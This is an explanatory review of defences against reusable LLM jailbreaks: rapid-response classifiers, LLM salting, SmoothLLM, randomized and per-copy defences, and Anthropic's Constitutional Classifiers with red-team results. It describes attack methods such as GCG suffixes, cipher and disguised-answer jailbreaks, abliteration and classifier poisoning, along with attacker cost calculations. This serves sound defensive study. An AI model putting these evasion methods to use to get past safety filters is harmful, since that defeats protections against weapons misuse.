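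## Blocking known jailbreaks and the variants that follow

A provider that finds a jailbreak prompt in its logs can put the text on a list and refuse any request that contains it. Attackers get around the list by changing a few words, so the provider also has to block prompts it hasn't seen. Makers of security software had the same problem long before chatbots existed.

### Signatures and polymorphic code

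Antivirus programs and systems that watch networks for attacks have long relied on signatures, which are byte sequences from known malicious code. The software blocks anything that contains a signature, which works only if attackers reuse the same bytes.

Polymorphic code does the same thing in every copy but is written differently each time. *On the Infeasibility of Modeling Polymorphic Shellcode* (Song, Locasto and colleagues, 2007) measured how much it can vary. Shellcode is a small program that an attacker runs on a victim's computer by exploiting a software flaw. Polymorphic engines encrypt each copy with a new key. Only the decoder, the 30 to 50 bytes that undo the encryption, has to stay unencrypted, so the better engines vary the decoder too. The attacker can make each new copy with almost no effort and keep using the same exploit.

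Song and colleagues generated 10,000 decoders with each of six engines and scored their variety on a scale where random bytes score 1. The scores ranged from 0.07 to 0.91, but engines with high scores weren't always hard to block. CLET scored 0.63, yet all its decoders contained the same nine bytes, so a single signature could catch every one. They then hid those nine bytes by combining CLET with the highest-scoring engine.

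They also looked for a feature that decoders from all engines might share. A search program collected ten-byte sequences that modify nearby code, as a decoder does. It found about two million in several weeks, with no sign of running out, and as a group they looked much like random bytes. A defender could store two million signatures in about 20 megabytes, but the attacker can always produce another sequence. The evidence doesn't establish the team's claim that such code fills the whole space of possible sequences, because two million is a tiny fraction of the 2^80 possibilities and a complete decoder has to do more than the search required.

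Song and colleagues concluded that writing signatures after each attack could work only in the short term. They thought it more promising to model normal traffic and treat everything else as suspicious. The provider of a general-purpose chatbot can hardly do that, because people have legitimate reasons to ask about almost anything in almost any form.

### How rapid response works

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, also react to attacks after they happen, but their filter learns to recognize a whole family of prompts from one or a few examples. They proposed this because attackers had publicly broken even strong fixed defences within hours of release. The procedure has three steps:

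1. The provider notices a successful jailbreak, for instance by reviewing answers after users have received them.
2. A language model summarizes the strategy behind the prompt and writes many new prompts that apply the strategy to other harmful requests.
3. The provider retrains a safety classifier, a separate model that screens requests before they reach the chatbot, on the observed prompt, the generated variants and an equal number of harmless requests.

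Companies can block jailbreaks by filtering out bad prompts, without changing the chatbot itself. Filtering is much cheaper than retraining a large model, which is why companies can patch new jailbreaks so quickly, according to Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025).

Peng and colleagues tested the procedure on six published jailbreak strategies. One disguises a request as part of a programming task, another writes it in a cipher, and a third works up to it over a long conversation. They ran every strategy on three separate sets of 100 harmful requests. The first set supplied the observed examples, the second tested the same strategies, and the third tested modified versions that the filter hadn't seen, such as a different cipher. The filter, a small Meta classifier called Llama Guard 2, protected GPT-4o and two small open models.

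### What the retrained filter stopped

With one observed example of each strategy, the attack success rate fell by 99.6% on the same strategies and by 93.6% on the modified versions. Of every 1,000 attacks that would have worked before, about 4 still worked in the first case and 64 in the second.

Much of the improvement came from the generated variants. Averaged over both tests, attacks succeeded 12% of the time when the classifier was trained only on repeated copies of the observed prompts, and about 1.3% of the time when the language model had made 1,000 attempts at a variant for each strategy. The choice of language model mattered less, with the strongest lowering the success rate by about 40% compared with the weakest. The training examples apparently don't have to be perfect, since many of the variants were off target. One that was supposed to be about a bomb, for instance, was about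 a household warning device.

The team also tried a method closer to antivirus signatures, using a language model to write text patterns that match the known prompts and their variants. With one example per strategy, these patterns cut the success rate of the same strategies more than 15-fold. They lost much more of their effect on the modified versions than the retrained classifier did, as expected of a filter that matches only the surface of the text.

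The 93.6% probably overstates the protection against a determined attacker. Peng and colleagues fixed the modified versions in advance, while a real attacker could keep adjusting a prompt until it got past the updated filter. They acknowledge that attackers who know about the method might try to exploit its weaknesses.

The test also included no completely new strategies, because the filter had seen at least one example of each. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports that existing filters stopped as few as 12% of jailbreaks of kinds absent from their training. Its own filter picks out unfamiliar-looking prompts to learn from, and stopped all the jailbreaks after a median of two updates, half as many as Llama Guard needed. A filter that learns from examples may therefore do little against a new strategy until the provider catches the first ones.

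*Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses rapid response in its ASL-3 safeguards, the protections it introduced in 2025 for its more capable models, and that OpenAI has proposed similar methods. Huang's affiliation with Anthropic makes the first claim more credible, but the paper gives no results from actual use. It also shows that rapid response creates a new risk, because attackers can corrupt the classifier by slipping manipulated examples into its training data.

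### Wrongly refused requests

A filter that refused everything would stop every jailbreak, so the reductions mean little unless we also know how many harmless requests the filter blocks. Peng and colleagues set the retrained classifier's threshold to keep the refusal rate where it had been, and they report a minimal increase in refusals on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. This test was fairly easy because the harmless training examples also came from WildChat, and they note that the classifier had partly adapted to that collection.

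Huang and colleagues repeated the procedure with a newer classifier, Llama Guard 4, and measured wrongful refusals on four collections of harmless requests, two of them unrelated to WildChat. Without any manipulated examples, the classifier wrongly blocked between 0.8% and 3.2% of these requests.

Because jailbreaks are rare compared with ordinary requests, a filter that wrongly blocks just 1% of harmless requests can block far more of them than jailbreaks. If, for illustration, one request in 10,000 is a jailbreak, a filter with that error rate that catches every jailbreak will block about 100 harmless requests for each one. A single blocked request is then weak evidence of an attack.

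Wrongful refusals can also accumulate as a provider responds to more attacks. A provider that uses a list of text patterns refuses any request that matches one of them. If 6,000 patterns each block one harmless request in a million, and no two block the same request, the list blocks 0.6% of harmless requests. At one in 100,000 each, it blocks 6%. A provider that checks each new pattern against a few thousand harmless prompts can't tell these two cases apart. Retraining a single classifier keeps separate errors from adding up this way, but the provider still has to measure wrongful refusals again after each update.

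### What a new variant costs the attacker

How much an attacker loses to a filter depends on how much the filter blocks besides the prompt that the provider caught.

| What the provider blocks | What the attacker has to do next | Cost to the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| An exact string | Change the wording | Almost nothing |
| A family of variants | Modify the strategy until something gets through, or find a new one | Many failed queries, or the one-time cost again |
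| Harmful content, whatever the wording | Hide the content itself from the filter | Probably extra work on every request |

The differences can be large. Suppose, using the earlier invented prices, that a jailbreak strategy costs $300 to find and each query costs 5 cents, that three queries in four succeed, and that the provider reacts after 20 uses.

If the provider blocks only the exact string, and a program can write a new version for another 5 cents, the attacker pays about 7 cents per success once the $300 is spread over many uses, a third of a cent more than without the block.

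If the provider blocks the whole family and the attacker switches to a new strategy each time, each success costs about $20, as calculated earlier. It may be cheaper for the attacker to keep the old strategy and accept more failures. If blocking reduced success rates as much as it did in Peng and colleagues' test, a modified version of the strategy would succeed 4.8% of the time instead of 75%, at a cost of $1.04 per success. Even the unmodified strategy, which would succeed 0.3% of the time, would cost $16.67 per success. A filter that stops nearly every attempt may therefore only increase the number of queries the attacker needs, which are cheap to send.

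This calculation assumes that the remaining successes occur at random. If they all come from a few requests or one of the six strategies, an attacker who keeps retrying other requests or strategies will fail every time.

Some jailbreaks have a very large number of variants, because the attacker can change several settings without changing how the jailbreak works. Ten settings with twenty options each give 20^10 variants, or about ten trillion. A provider that blocked a thousand of them a day would need 28 million years to finish. It can still block them all if the variants share something that a classifier can learn, as CLET's decoders shared nine bytes.

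However, no list of rules will cover every family. In June 2026, NIST announced a proof by one of its scientists, Apostol Vassilev, that no finite set of guardrails is robust against all adversarial prompts. The proof doesn't show how to find the prompts that get through, so it leaves open how much an attacker would have to spend. Vassilev recommends searching continuously for new attacks, updating the guardrails each time and preparing to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. He aims to make finding a new exploit cost more than attackers can afford, which amounts to raising F and spreading it over fewer uses.

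### Screening answers and watching accounts

Security researchers detected polymorphic code by looking at what it does when it runs. *Generic Detection of Code Injection Attacks* describes a system that runs suspicious network data on a simulated processor and checks for behaviour typical of shellcode. It needs no signature for each exploit and can detect shellcode that decrypts itself. Rewriting the bytes doesn't help the attacker much if the code still has to do the same things.

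The counterpart for a chatbot is to screen its answers. Thousands of differently worded jailbreaks may all be attempts to get the same dangerous instructions, and a filter that detects those instructions doesn't need to detect the prompts. Providers can also train classifiers on written rules about prohibited content, without waiting for examples of an attack.

Screening answers thoroughly takes time and computation, and chatbots usually display an answer while they are still writing it. Peng and colleagues therefore assumed that the provider could detect a harmful answer only after the user had received it. An attacker may also get the model to disguise its answer, though someone then has to recover the content.

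Whether the filter can judge harm matters too. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, point out that output filters are trivial to build when it is easy to tell whether an answer is harmful. They also prove that, for some specially constructed models, no prompt filter can tell harmful prompts from innocent ones if it runs much faster than the model and can't see inside it. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which are problems that nobody can solve without a set amount of computation.

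A provider can also look at the account instead of the individual prompt. Someone who tries hundreds of variants leaves a long record of blocked requests, whatever the wording. Suppose the provider closes an account after five blocked requests and a new account costs the attacker $10. Each failure then costs the attacker $2 more. The other prices are the same as before.

| Attack | Success rate per attempt | Cost per success, queries only | Cost per success, with account closures |
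|---|---|---|---|
| Before the filter update | 75% | $0.07 | $0.73 |
| Modified strategy after the update | 4.8% | $1.04 | $40.71 |
| Same strategy after the update | 0.3% | $16.67 | $681.33 |

If failed attempts get accounts closed, finding a new strategy every 20 uses costs roughly $21 per success, and retrying a modified strategy costs about twice as much. If accounts stay open, retrying costs about a twentieth as much as finding a new strategy. Family-level blocking therefore works much better with account closures, because the attacker then has to pay the one-time cost of finding a strategy again.

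The provider can't close accounts this strictly, though, because a filter that wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests would block an ordinary user five times in about 500 requests. The provider would have to consider how often the blocks occur and how serious the requests are, or have a person review the account before closing it. Attackers can also spread their attempts over many accounts, so closing accounts only works to the extent that new ones are expensive or hard to open.

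Peng and colleagues expect rapid response to work best when attackers need a long series of answers to do harm, or try out a jailbreak on mild requests before using it for something dangerous. The provider then has time to notice and retrain the filter. They warn that rapid response alone may be inadequate if a single answer can cause serious harm, because the provider learns about a new strategy only after it has worked.

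## Salting, randomization and model diversity as defences against reuse

A filter can block a new jailbreak strategy only after the provider has seen an example. Another approach is to make every deployed model slightly different, so that an attack computed on one copy fails on the others even if nobody has noticed it yet. The security software company Sophos proposed this for language models in October 2025 and called it "LLM salting". In *Locking it down*, Vörös (2025) compares jailbreaks computed on a public model to rainbow tables, because many companies build their products on the same few models and change them very little.

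### Rotating the refusal direction

Salting alters the refusal direction, the pattern of internal activations that successful suffixes suppress. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found such a direction in each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion weights. For each model, they computed candidate directions at every layer and at several positions in the text, then kept the one that best controlled refusals on a separate set of instructions.

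Let x be the activations and r the refusal direction, scaled to length 1. The team erased the direction by replacing x with

x − (r·x)r

at every layer and position, and the models mostly stopped refusing harmful requests.

On Qwen 1.8B, an adversarial suffix lowered the activations' similarity to r almost to the level seen with harmless requests, while random suffixes of the same length left it high. The parts of the network that normally contribute most to r shifted their attention from the request to the suffix. Arditi and colleagues caution that they studied only one suffix on one model.

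Vörös fine-tunes a model so that it still refuses harmful requests but with different activations. The training minimizes the sum of two terms:

ordinary training loss + penalty for similarity to r on harmful prompts.

The ordinary loss keeps the answers coherent and preserves the refusals. The penalty depends on the cosine of the angle between the activations and r, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 at right angles and −1 in opposite directions. Vörös applies the penalty only at layers 16 to 20, where the activations resemble r most closely during refusals. The training data is 90% ordinary instructions and 10% harmful requests from Zou and colleagues' AdvBench collection.

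### The test on precomputed suffixes

Vörös tested salting on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-7B, using 300 GCG suffixes for each model, all of which had worked on the original version. After salting, 2.75% still worked on Llama-2 and 1.35% on Vicuna. On Llama-2, ordinary fine-tuning and changes to the system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives its model) left roughly 40–60% of the suffixes working.

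Ordinary fine-tuning barely moved the refusal direction, yet about half the suffixes stopped working. The suffixes must therefore also depend on other details of the model, so any customization gives some protection against copied ones.

At 2.75%, about eight suffixes on an attacker's list of 300 still work. If these are universal, the attacker will find the first after about 33 tries on average and can then use only that one for every request. At five cents a query, the search costs less than $2. If each suffix works only on the request it was made for, the attacker can't reuse it on others.

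The salted models scored about the same as the originals on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge (46.8% for Llama-2 and 49.2% for Vicuna). This suggests that they kept their knowledge, but MMLU is a poor test of whether they wrongly refuse harmless requests, because its scores barely change when a model's tendency to refuse does. When Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction from the largest Llama-3 model, its score only fell from 79.9% to 79.8%.

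The test requests also came from AdvBench, so the salted models may have been trained to refuse some of them. This is less of a concern because a model fine-tuned on the same data without the penalty remained much more vulnerable.

An announcement before the conference talk, Vörös and Gelman (2025), in *Getting salty with LLMs*, claims that salting forces attackers to recompute their attacks for each salted copy. The experiment doesn't establish this, because it tested only suffixes computed on the unsalted model. It leaves open

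- how much a new search on the salted model would cost;
- whether a suffix computed on one salted copy works on another;
- whether one search over several salted copies produces a suffix that works on all of them.

GCG was also the only attack in the test. Vörös leaves larger models for future work, along with two other attacks, AutoDAN and TAP (which uses a language model to rewrite prompts). The two models he tested date from 2023.

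Vörös presented the work on October 22, 2025, at the Conference on Applied Machine Learning in Information Security. The survey *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024) lists a paper on the work in the conference proceedings. The published figures come from the vendor, and there seems to be no independent test so far.

### Random changes to each prompt

A salted model stays the same until the company salts it again. A defender can instead make new random changes for every request. *SmoothLLM* (2023) relies on GCG suffixes being fragile. Randomly changing a patch of characters one-tenth as long as the suffix, or inserting that many extra characters, cut the attack's success rate to below 1%. The defence changes random characters in several copies of each prompt, runs the model on all of them and takes a majority vote on whether to comply.

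Suppose that a suffix survives the changes in any one copy with probability p, and that the defence uses 11 copies. The attack gets through if at least six copies comply, which happens with probability

Σ C(11, i) pⁱ (1 − p)^(11−i),

where i runs from 6 to 11 and C(11, i) is the number of ways to choose i copies out of 11. With p = 1%, this is less than one in a billion. With p = 70%, it is 92%. The vote nearly eliminates fragile attacks but makes a sturdy one more reliable. The measured 1% is also an average over many suffixes, so a few may be much sturdier than the rest. The defender, meanwhile, pays for 11 runs of the model on every request.

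Random typing errors should do little against a handwritten jailbreak, because its meaning survives a few wrong letters. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) proposes rewriting the whole prompt in ways that preserve its meaning. The paper reports that, in tests with three models and three kinds of jailbreak, this defence balanced robustness and ordinary usefulness better than the other defences compared. But such rewrites may also preserve a jailbreak that works through persuasion or a fictional scene.

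### Attacks that average over the randomness

An attacker who knows how a defence makes its random changes can search for an input that survives most of them. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) developed a method for this, expectation over transformation, in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. They wanted to make objects that fool a classifier from any angle, so they used the random changes that occur when someone photographs an object.

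An ordinary targeted attack looks for an altered image x′ that maximizes log P(y | x′), where y is the wrong label that the attacker wants. Expectation over transformation maximizes

E[log P(y | t(x′))],

the average over random transformations t, while limiting how different the image looks on average. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the attacker can draw a few transformations at each step, average their gradients and adjust the image accordingly. A universal perturbation comes from the same kind of search, except that it averages over many images instead of many transformations.

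"Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples" (Athalye et al., 2018) describes a test of 1,000 altered images, each under 1,000 random combinations of rotation, rescaling, shifting, noise and changes in brightness. On average, the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label 96.4% of the time. The researchers also 3D-printed a turtle with an altered surface pattern. In 100 photographs from different viewpoints, the classifier labelled it a rifle 82 times and a turtle twice. It labelled a baseball, altered to be classified as an espresso, as an espresso in 59 of 100 photographs. Wider ranges of transformations generally required larger alterations, so randomness constrains the attacker.

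A year later, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) used the method to attack defences in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They studied nine defences from papers that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted. Seven relied on making gradients useless to the attacker, which makes adversarial inputs harder to find but does not remove them. They broke six of these seven completely and one partially.

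One of the six defences randomly resized each image and then added a random border. Its designers' strongest attack left the classifier with 32.8% accuracy, and they considered it "computationally impossible" to attack a larger range of random choices. An attack using expectation over transformation reduced the accuracy to zero, even when an attack counted as successful only if it worked ten times out of ten.

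This defence has about 12,500 possible combinations of size and position, three times the number of values in the original Unix salt, but a single altered image works against practically all of them.

Another defence randomly switched off parts of the network. An attack that averaged ten gradients at each step reduced its accuracy to zero at the usual limit on pixel changes. Each step of the search then takes about ten times as much computation, but the finished image takes no more effort to use, so in the cost model F rises tenfold and m stays the same. The 2018 paper argues that a defence has not increased robustness if it only makes an attack take ten seconds instead of one. This is clearly right when the search takes seconds, though a tenfold increase might deter someone whose search already takes weeks.

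The paper also lists five warning signs of useless gradients, such as a one-step attack working better than a longer search. Researchers began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) showed that the list doesn't cover every case. They found that defences based on random noise often owe most of their apparent robustness to useless gradients.

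Averaging over SmoothLLM's random changes would take more computation, because a suffix search has to test whole tokens. With ten random versions of every candidate, the standard GCG search for one request would grow from 256,000 evaluations to 2.56 million. An attacker could often run that many, but the search would succeed only if some suffixes still work after the changes, and the image results can't establish whether any do.

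### Secret keys and different copies

In the 2018 attacks, the attacker knew the network's weights and the rules for generating the random changes, but not the values drawn. A defender can try to withhold more. Secret-key preprocessing, for example, scrambles an image's pixels in an order only the defender knows, and the network learns to classify the scrambled images. An attacker without the key can't exactly reproduce the defended system.

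*Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Buyers* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) uses secret keys to protect the buyers of an image classifier from one another. It assumes that an attacker can query their own copy about a million times but can make only a few attempts on the victim's copy. For instance, the owner of a self-driving car could test altered road signs on that car, then put the most effective one where other cars will pass it.

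For buyer i, the seller adds a component Rᵢ, generated from a secret seed, to the scores of the original classifier M:

copyᵢ(x) = M(x) + Rᵢ(x), rescaled.

The added component creates steep bumps in the scores, in different places for each buyer's copy. These bumps draw the attacker's search towards wrong answers that exist only in that copy. The seller can make many copies without retraining, and accuracy on a traffic-sign dataset falls only from 95.8% to 95.3%.

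In one test on traffic signs, 0.5% of the adversarial images found on one copy of a model also worked on another. For copies that were instead trained separately with different random seeds, the figure was 6.5%. The protection varies with the attack and the dataset. A follow-up paper, *Adaptive Attractors* (Zhang, Fang and Chang, 2023), reports rates of up to 9.2% for the same method.

Other researchers train several models together and penalize attacks that transfer between them. The computation grows with the square of the number of models, and the two experiments that the 2021 paper cites stopped at two and six models. One group suggested putting these models behind a single service and choosing one at random to answer each request, which is a simple moving-target defence.

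With six models, an attack that works on only one reaches that model one time in six. An attacker who can resend the request therefore needs six times as many queries, which raises the running cost per success from about 7 cents to 40 cents at the earlier invented prices. If the attack works on all six models, the pool gives no protection.

An attacker can also acquire several copies and search for an input that fools all of them. The success rate of such inputs against another buyer's copy rose in proportion to the number of copies the attacker held. The follow-up reduces this problem by strengthening the added component on images where the original classifier is either very confident or nearly undecided. One attack's success rate then levelled off at around 15%, even with 40 copies. A second attack couldn't handle more than ten copies, so it is unclear whether its success rate would also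 have levelled off.

The 15% may reflect the limits of the attack more than the strength of the defence, because the change also made it harder for attackers to fool their own copy. One attack's success rate there fell from 97.5% to 44.3%. Zhang and colleagues expect the attack's search to cycle instead of reaching an answer. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner repeatedly broke defences that obstruct the search by using a better one.

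### How far the password analogy holds

Two salted language models have a great deal in common, unlike hashes made with different salts, which are unrelated. They start from the same weights, have to answer the same harmless questions and are supposed to refuse the same harmful ones. The unchanged MMLU scores make salting more practical as a product, but they are also a sign of how much the copies still share.

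The 2023 paper on image classifiers includes a simple model of this problem. The effect of an attack on copy i is

Cᵢ = ηO + (1 − η)Rᵢ,

and the attack works if Cᵢ exceeds some threshold. O is the part of the effect that all copies share, Rᵢ here stands for the part specific to copy i, and η is a number between 0 and 1. A good password salt corresponds to η = 0.

Suppose an attacker searches for an input with a high average effect over k copies of a model. The effect on each copy has a part shared by all copies and a part specific to that copy. If the specific parts vary independently, the spread of their average shrinks in proportion to 1/√k, so with 16 copies it is a quarter of what it is with one. The shared part doesn't shrink, so adding copies makes the search favour weaknesses that all copies have in common, if there are any.

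The penalty that Vörös describes contains no random value, unlike a password salt, which is drawn at random from a very large set. Two companies that salt the same base model with the same data would push its activations away from the same direction r. Vörös suspects that salting effectively inverts the refusal direction. If so, the two salted models might resemble each other more than either resembles the original, because a direction has only one opposite. Sophos could address this by giving each company its own random target direction, since the thousands of activations in each layer leave room for a great many directions nearly at right angles to one another.

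*Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (2026) replaces the activations that trigger refusal with random substitutes and adjusts later parts of the network to recognize them. This is meant to hinder abliteration, in which someone who has a model's weights edits them to remove the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues estimate that abliteration costs less than $5 in computing for a model with 70 billion weights.

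Random substitutes of this kind wouldn't necessarily stop a suffix. If the later parts of the network compensated perfectly, the model would respond to every text, including the suffix, exactly as before. The same is true of the rotated network that Gupta and colleagues described, since changes to its input affect it just as they affect the original. To stop precomputed suffixes, salting has to change how the model responds to adversarial text without changing how it responds to ordinary text.

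A salted model can be better protected than a salted password in one respect. Someone who steals a password file usually gets the salts too, but a company that runs a salted model on its own servers can keep the weights private, so an attacker can't run the ordinary gradient search on that model. However, anyone can download the public base model, apply the published salting procedure several times and search for a suffix that works on all the resulting models.

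### Measuring the cost against k copies

An experiment on how the attacker's cost grows with the number of salted copies would show whether salting deserves its name. Researchers could

1. make 64 copies of a model, each with its own random salt, and set half of them aside;
2. compute one suffix on k of the remaining copies together, for k = 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, and record the computation;
3. try each suffix on the copies set aside, using new requests;
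4. repeat the experiment with ordinary fine-tuned copies for comparison.

Each value of k would need several searches, because Meade and colleagues found that results vary greatly between searches on the same model. The result should be a curve of success rate on unseen copies against k, with the computation required for each point.

If salting worked like a password salt, the curve would stay near zero, and breaking k copies would take k separate searches. The curve will rise if the copies share a weakness, and beyond some number of copies the attacker will not need to include more in the search.

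The table shows what this would mean for an attacker who wants to reach 1,000 companies that all salt the same base model. It uses the invented figure of $300 from earlier for a search on one copy, and assumes that the cost rises in proportion to the number of copies searched. It leaves out the cost of making copies and sending queries.

| Situation | Cost of searching | Companies the attack works on | Cost per company |
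|---|---|---|---|
| No salting | $300 | 750 | $0.40 |
| Every copy needs its own search | $300,000 | 750 | $400 |
| A search over 8 copies also works on the others | $2,400 | 750 | $3.20 |
| A search over 40 copies works on 15% of all copies | $12,000 | 150 | $80 |

In the third row, salting multiplies the attacker's cost by eight, no matter how many companies adopt it. In the last row, the attacker pays 200 times as much per company as without salting, but 150 companies are still exposed.

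Existing results suggest that an attacker may need only a few copies when models differ only through ordinary training. Eight near-copies were usually enough for Schaeffer and colleagues' image jailbreaks, and three fine-tuned models were enough for Zhe and colleagues' suffixes. But those models weren't designed to resist each other's attacks. On Llama-2, salting stopped far more of the precomputed suffixes than ordinary fine-tuning did, so an attacker would probably need more salted copies than ordinary ones.

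## Classifiers built to stop universal jailbreaks, measured in red-team hours

Salting is meant to stop attacks from spreading from one model to another. Anthropic, which develops Claude, has focused on how many requests a single jailbreak can unlock on one model. Its Constitutional Classifiers screen prompts and answers for information about weapons of mass destruction. The company tests them by paying people to look for one jailbreak that works on every question on a list.

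### Why universal jailbreaks came first

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a universal jailbreak as a prompting method that reliably gets past the safeguards on the vast majority of questions in one subject and produces detailed, specific answers. The researchers worry most about attackers without scientific training, who need help with almost every step and can't tell a right answer from a wrong one. A jailbreak that works only now and then is of little use to them.

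In a long project, an attacker also has to search again whenever a jailbreak can't be reused. Suppose that finding a jailbreak takes 30 hours and the project requires 50 answers. The search takes 30 hours in total with a universal jailbreak, but 1,500 hours if every question needs its own. Most real attacks fall somewhere in between, because a jailbreak that isn't universal may still work on several questions.

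Sharma and colleagues illustrate the benefit of blocking universal jailbreaks with a project of 50 steps that must all succeed. A step works 95% of the time if the model gives a fully detailed answer and 50% of the time if it gives half the detail. With an unguarded model, the whole project succeeds with probability 0.95^50, or about 8%. For the guarded model, they start from the record of their best red-teamer (someone who attacks a system to test it), who got full detail on 60% of the questions, and assume half the detail on the rest. The average chance per step is then

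0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 77%,

and the chance of completing all 50 steps is about two in a million, or 36,000 times lower. (Their own simulation gives a median reduction of about 100,000.)

This calculation gives the attacker only one attempt at each step. If the attacker notices each failed step and can repeat it once with the same chance of success, the project succeeds 88% of the time with the unguarded model and 6.6% with the guarded one, only a 13-fold difference. Sharma and colleagues call their mathematical model illustrative and acknowledge that non-experts could recover from some errors. The very large reductions in success therefore apply only to projects where mistakes go unnoticed or are impractical to correct.

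### How the first classifiers work

Training starts from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and prohibited content. High-school chemistry is on the permitted side, for example, and purifying restricted chemicals is on the other. The developers then

1. have a model without refusal training write questions and answers for the items on both lists;
2. translate, reword and disguise these examples, partly in the style of known jailbreaks, and have a model invent further attacks;
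3. train the classifiers on the results, together with a large collection of ordinary harmless text.

To cover a new danger, the developers can edit the list and retrain.

One classifier checks the prompt, and the other scores the answer after every token and cuts it off if the score passes a threshold. This mostly avoids the delay in detection that Peng and colleagues assumed. In a test with 10,000 attempted jailbreaks, the second classifier cut the answer off too late in 117 cases. The developers also trained the prompt classifier to block requests for coded answers, because the second classifier might not recognize those answers without the prompt.

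### A private programme and a public demonstration

Anthropic ran two large tests of these classifiers on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The bug bounty company HackerOne helped run the first, and Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants to take part. The second was open to anyone. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports its results.

| | Private programme | Public demonstration |
|---|---|---|
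| Length | Two months | Seven days |
| Participants | 183 active | 339 |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 | 3,700 |
| Target questions | 10 | 8 |
| Highest reward | $15,000 | $20,000 |
| Total paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One, and one borderline |

In the private programme, a language model compared each answer with a list of points that unguarded models usually included. An answer counted as a success if it scored at least half as well as an unguarded model's. Participants submitted 113 reports. Nine succeeded on more than six questions, but none succeeded on all ten. When Sharma and colleagues required full detail, no report succeeded on more than five questions, and no participant succeeded on more than six, even with all their reports combined. One report that had looked universal depended on a software error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier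 flagged an answer.

The prototype achieved this while refusing about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for use in a product. Sharma and colleagues then built a version that used less compute and tested it on automatically generated attacks, not the 4,720 hours of human attacks the prototype had faced. The new version lowered the attacks' success rate from 86% to 4.4%, raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations and increased compute by 23.7%.

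The grading was also imperfect. In many of the best reports, red-teamers had reworded the question to sound harmless or had drawn out answers so long that they covered many of the listed points. Sharma and colleagues think many high-scoring answers were much less useful than those of an unguarded model.

All eight questions in the public demonstration were about chemical weapons. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but four participants then did. Anthropic judged one jailbreak universal. It judged another borderline because the participant had to supply parts of one answer and substantially rework the prompt for some questions. Participants had two advantages over real attackers. An automatic grader told them whether an answer was good enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal operation, Anthropic could have investigated accounts with many blocked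 requests and updated the classifiers.

The private programme also gives some idea of what an attacker can do without a universal jailbreak. More than 30 reports succeeded on the easiest question, compared with four on the hardest. A trained chemist who lacks a single detail may need to ask only one question, and if it resembles the easiest one, the lack of a universal jailbreak gives little protection. The case for stopping universal jailbreaks first is therefore stronger for unskilled attackers with long projects than for skilled ones.

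### The second version

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways around the first design. Some attackers scattered a request among harmless-looking pieces of text, and others had the model disguise its answer so that it made sense only alongside the prompt. Disguises can make the model much less useful. Two such attacks lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. This loss affects every question an attacker asks, however easily they found the jailbreak, but the difference between the two scores suggests that less damaging disguises may exist.

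The team replaced the two classifiers with an "exchange" classifier, which scores the answer together with the prompt. It was more robust but cost 50% more to run. They reduced the cost by having a cheap classifier check every exchange and pass only suspicious ones to a better classifier. Since the first stage doesn't refuse anything itself, it can raise many false alarms without annoying users. OpenAI has a similar two-stage system, although its first stage looks for sensitive topics rather than jailbreaks.

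In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, which computes a score from the activations that Claude produces anyway while writing. For the token at position t, the score is

z_t = W·ψ_t + b,

where ψ_t contains the activations from all layers, and training sets the weights W and the constant b. On an open model with 27 billion weights, this would take about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion weights would take about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

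Training such a probe is awkward because each label covers a whole exchange. A harmful answer may open with several harmless sentences, and ordinary training would teach the probe to treat those as suspicious. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the scores over 16 tokens and weight the error at each position by

w_t = exp(z̄_t) / Σ exp(z̄_u),

where z̄_t is the averaged score and the sum runs over all positions u. Positions that the probe scores as harmless then hardly count, so it isn't penalized for passing a harmless opening. A confident false alarm counts heavily. If the probe flags an exchange, a separate classifier scores it too, and the system combines the two scores as 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier.

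The table compares the team's rebuilt version of the older design with its three successors. In these tests, participants tried to answer eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

| System | Attempts | Jailbreaks for six or more questions | Jailbreaks for all eight | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100 | 0.073% |
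| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is large and well supported. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that applying the final system to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic would add roughly 1% to the computation required.

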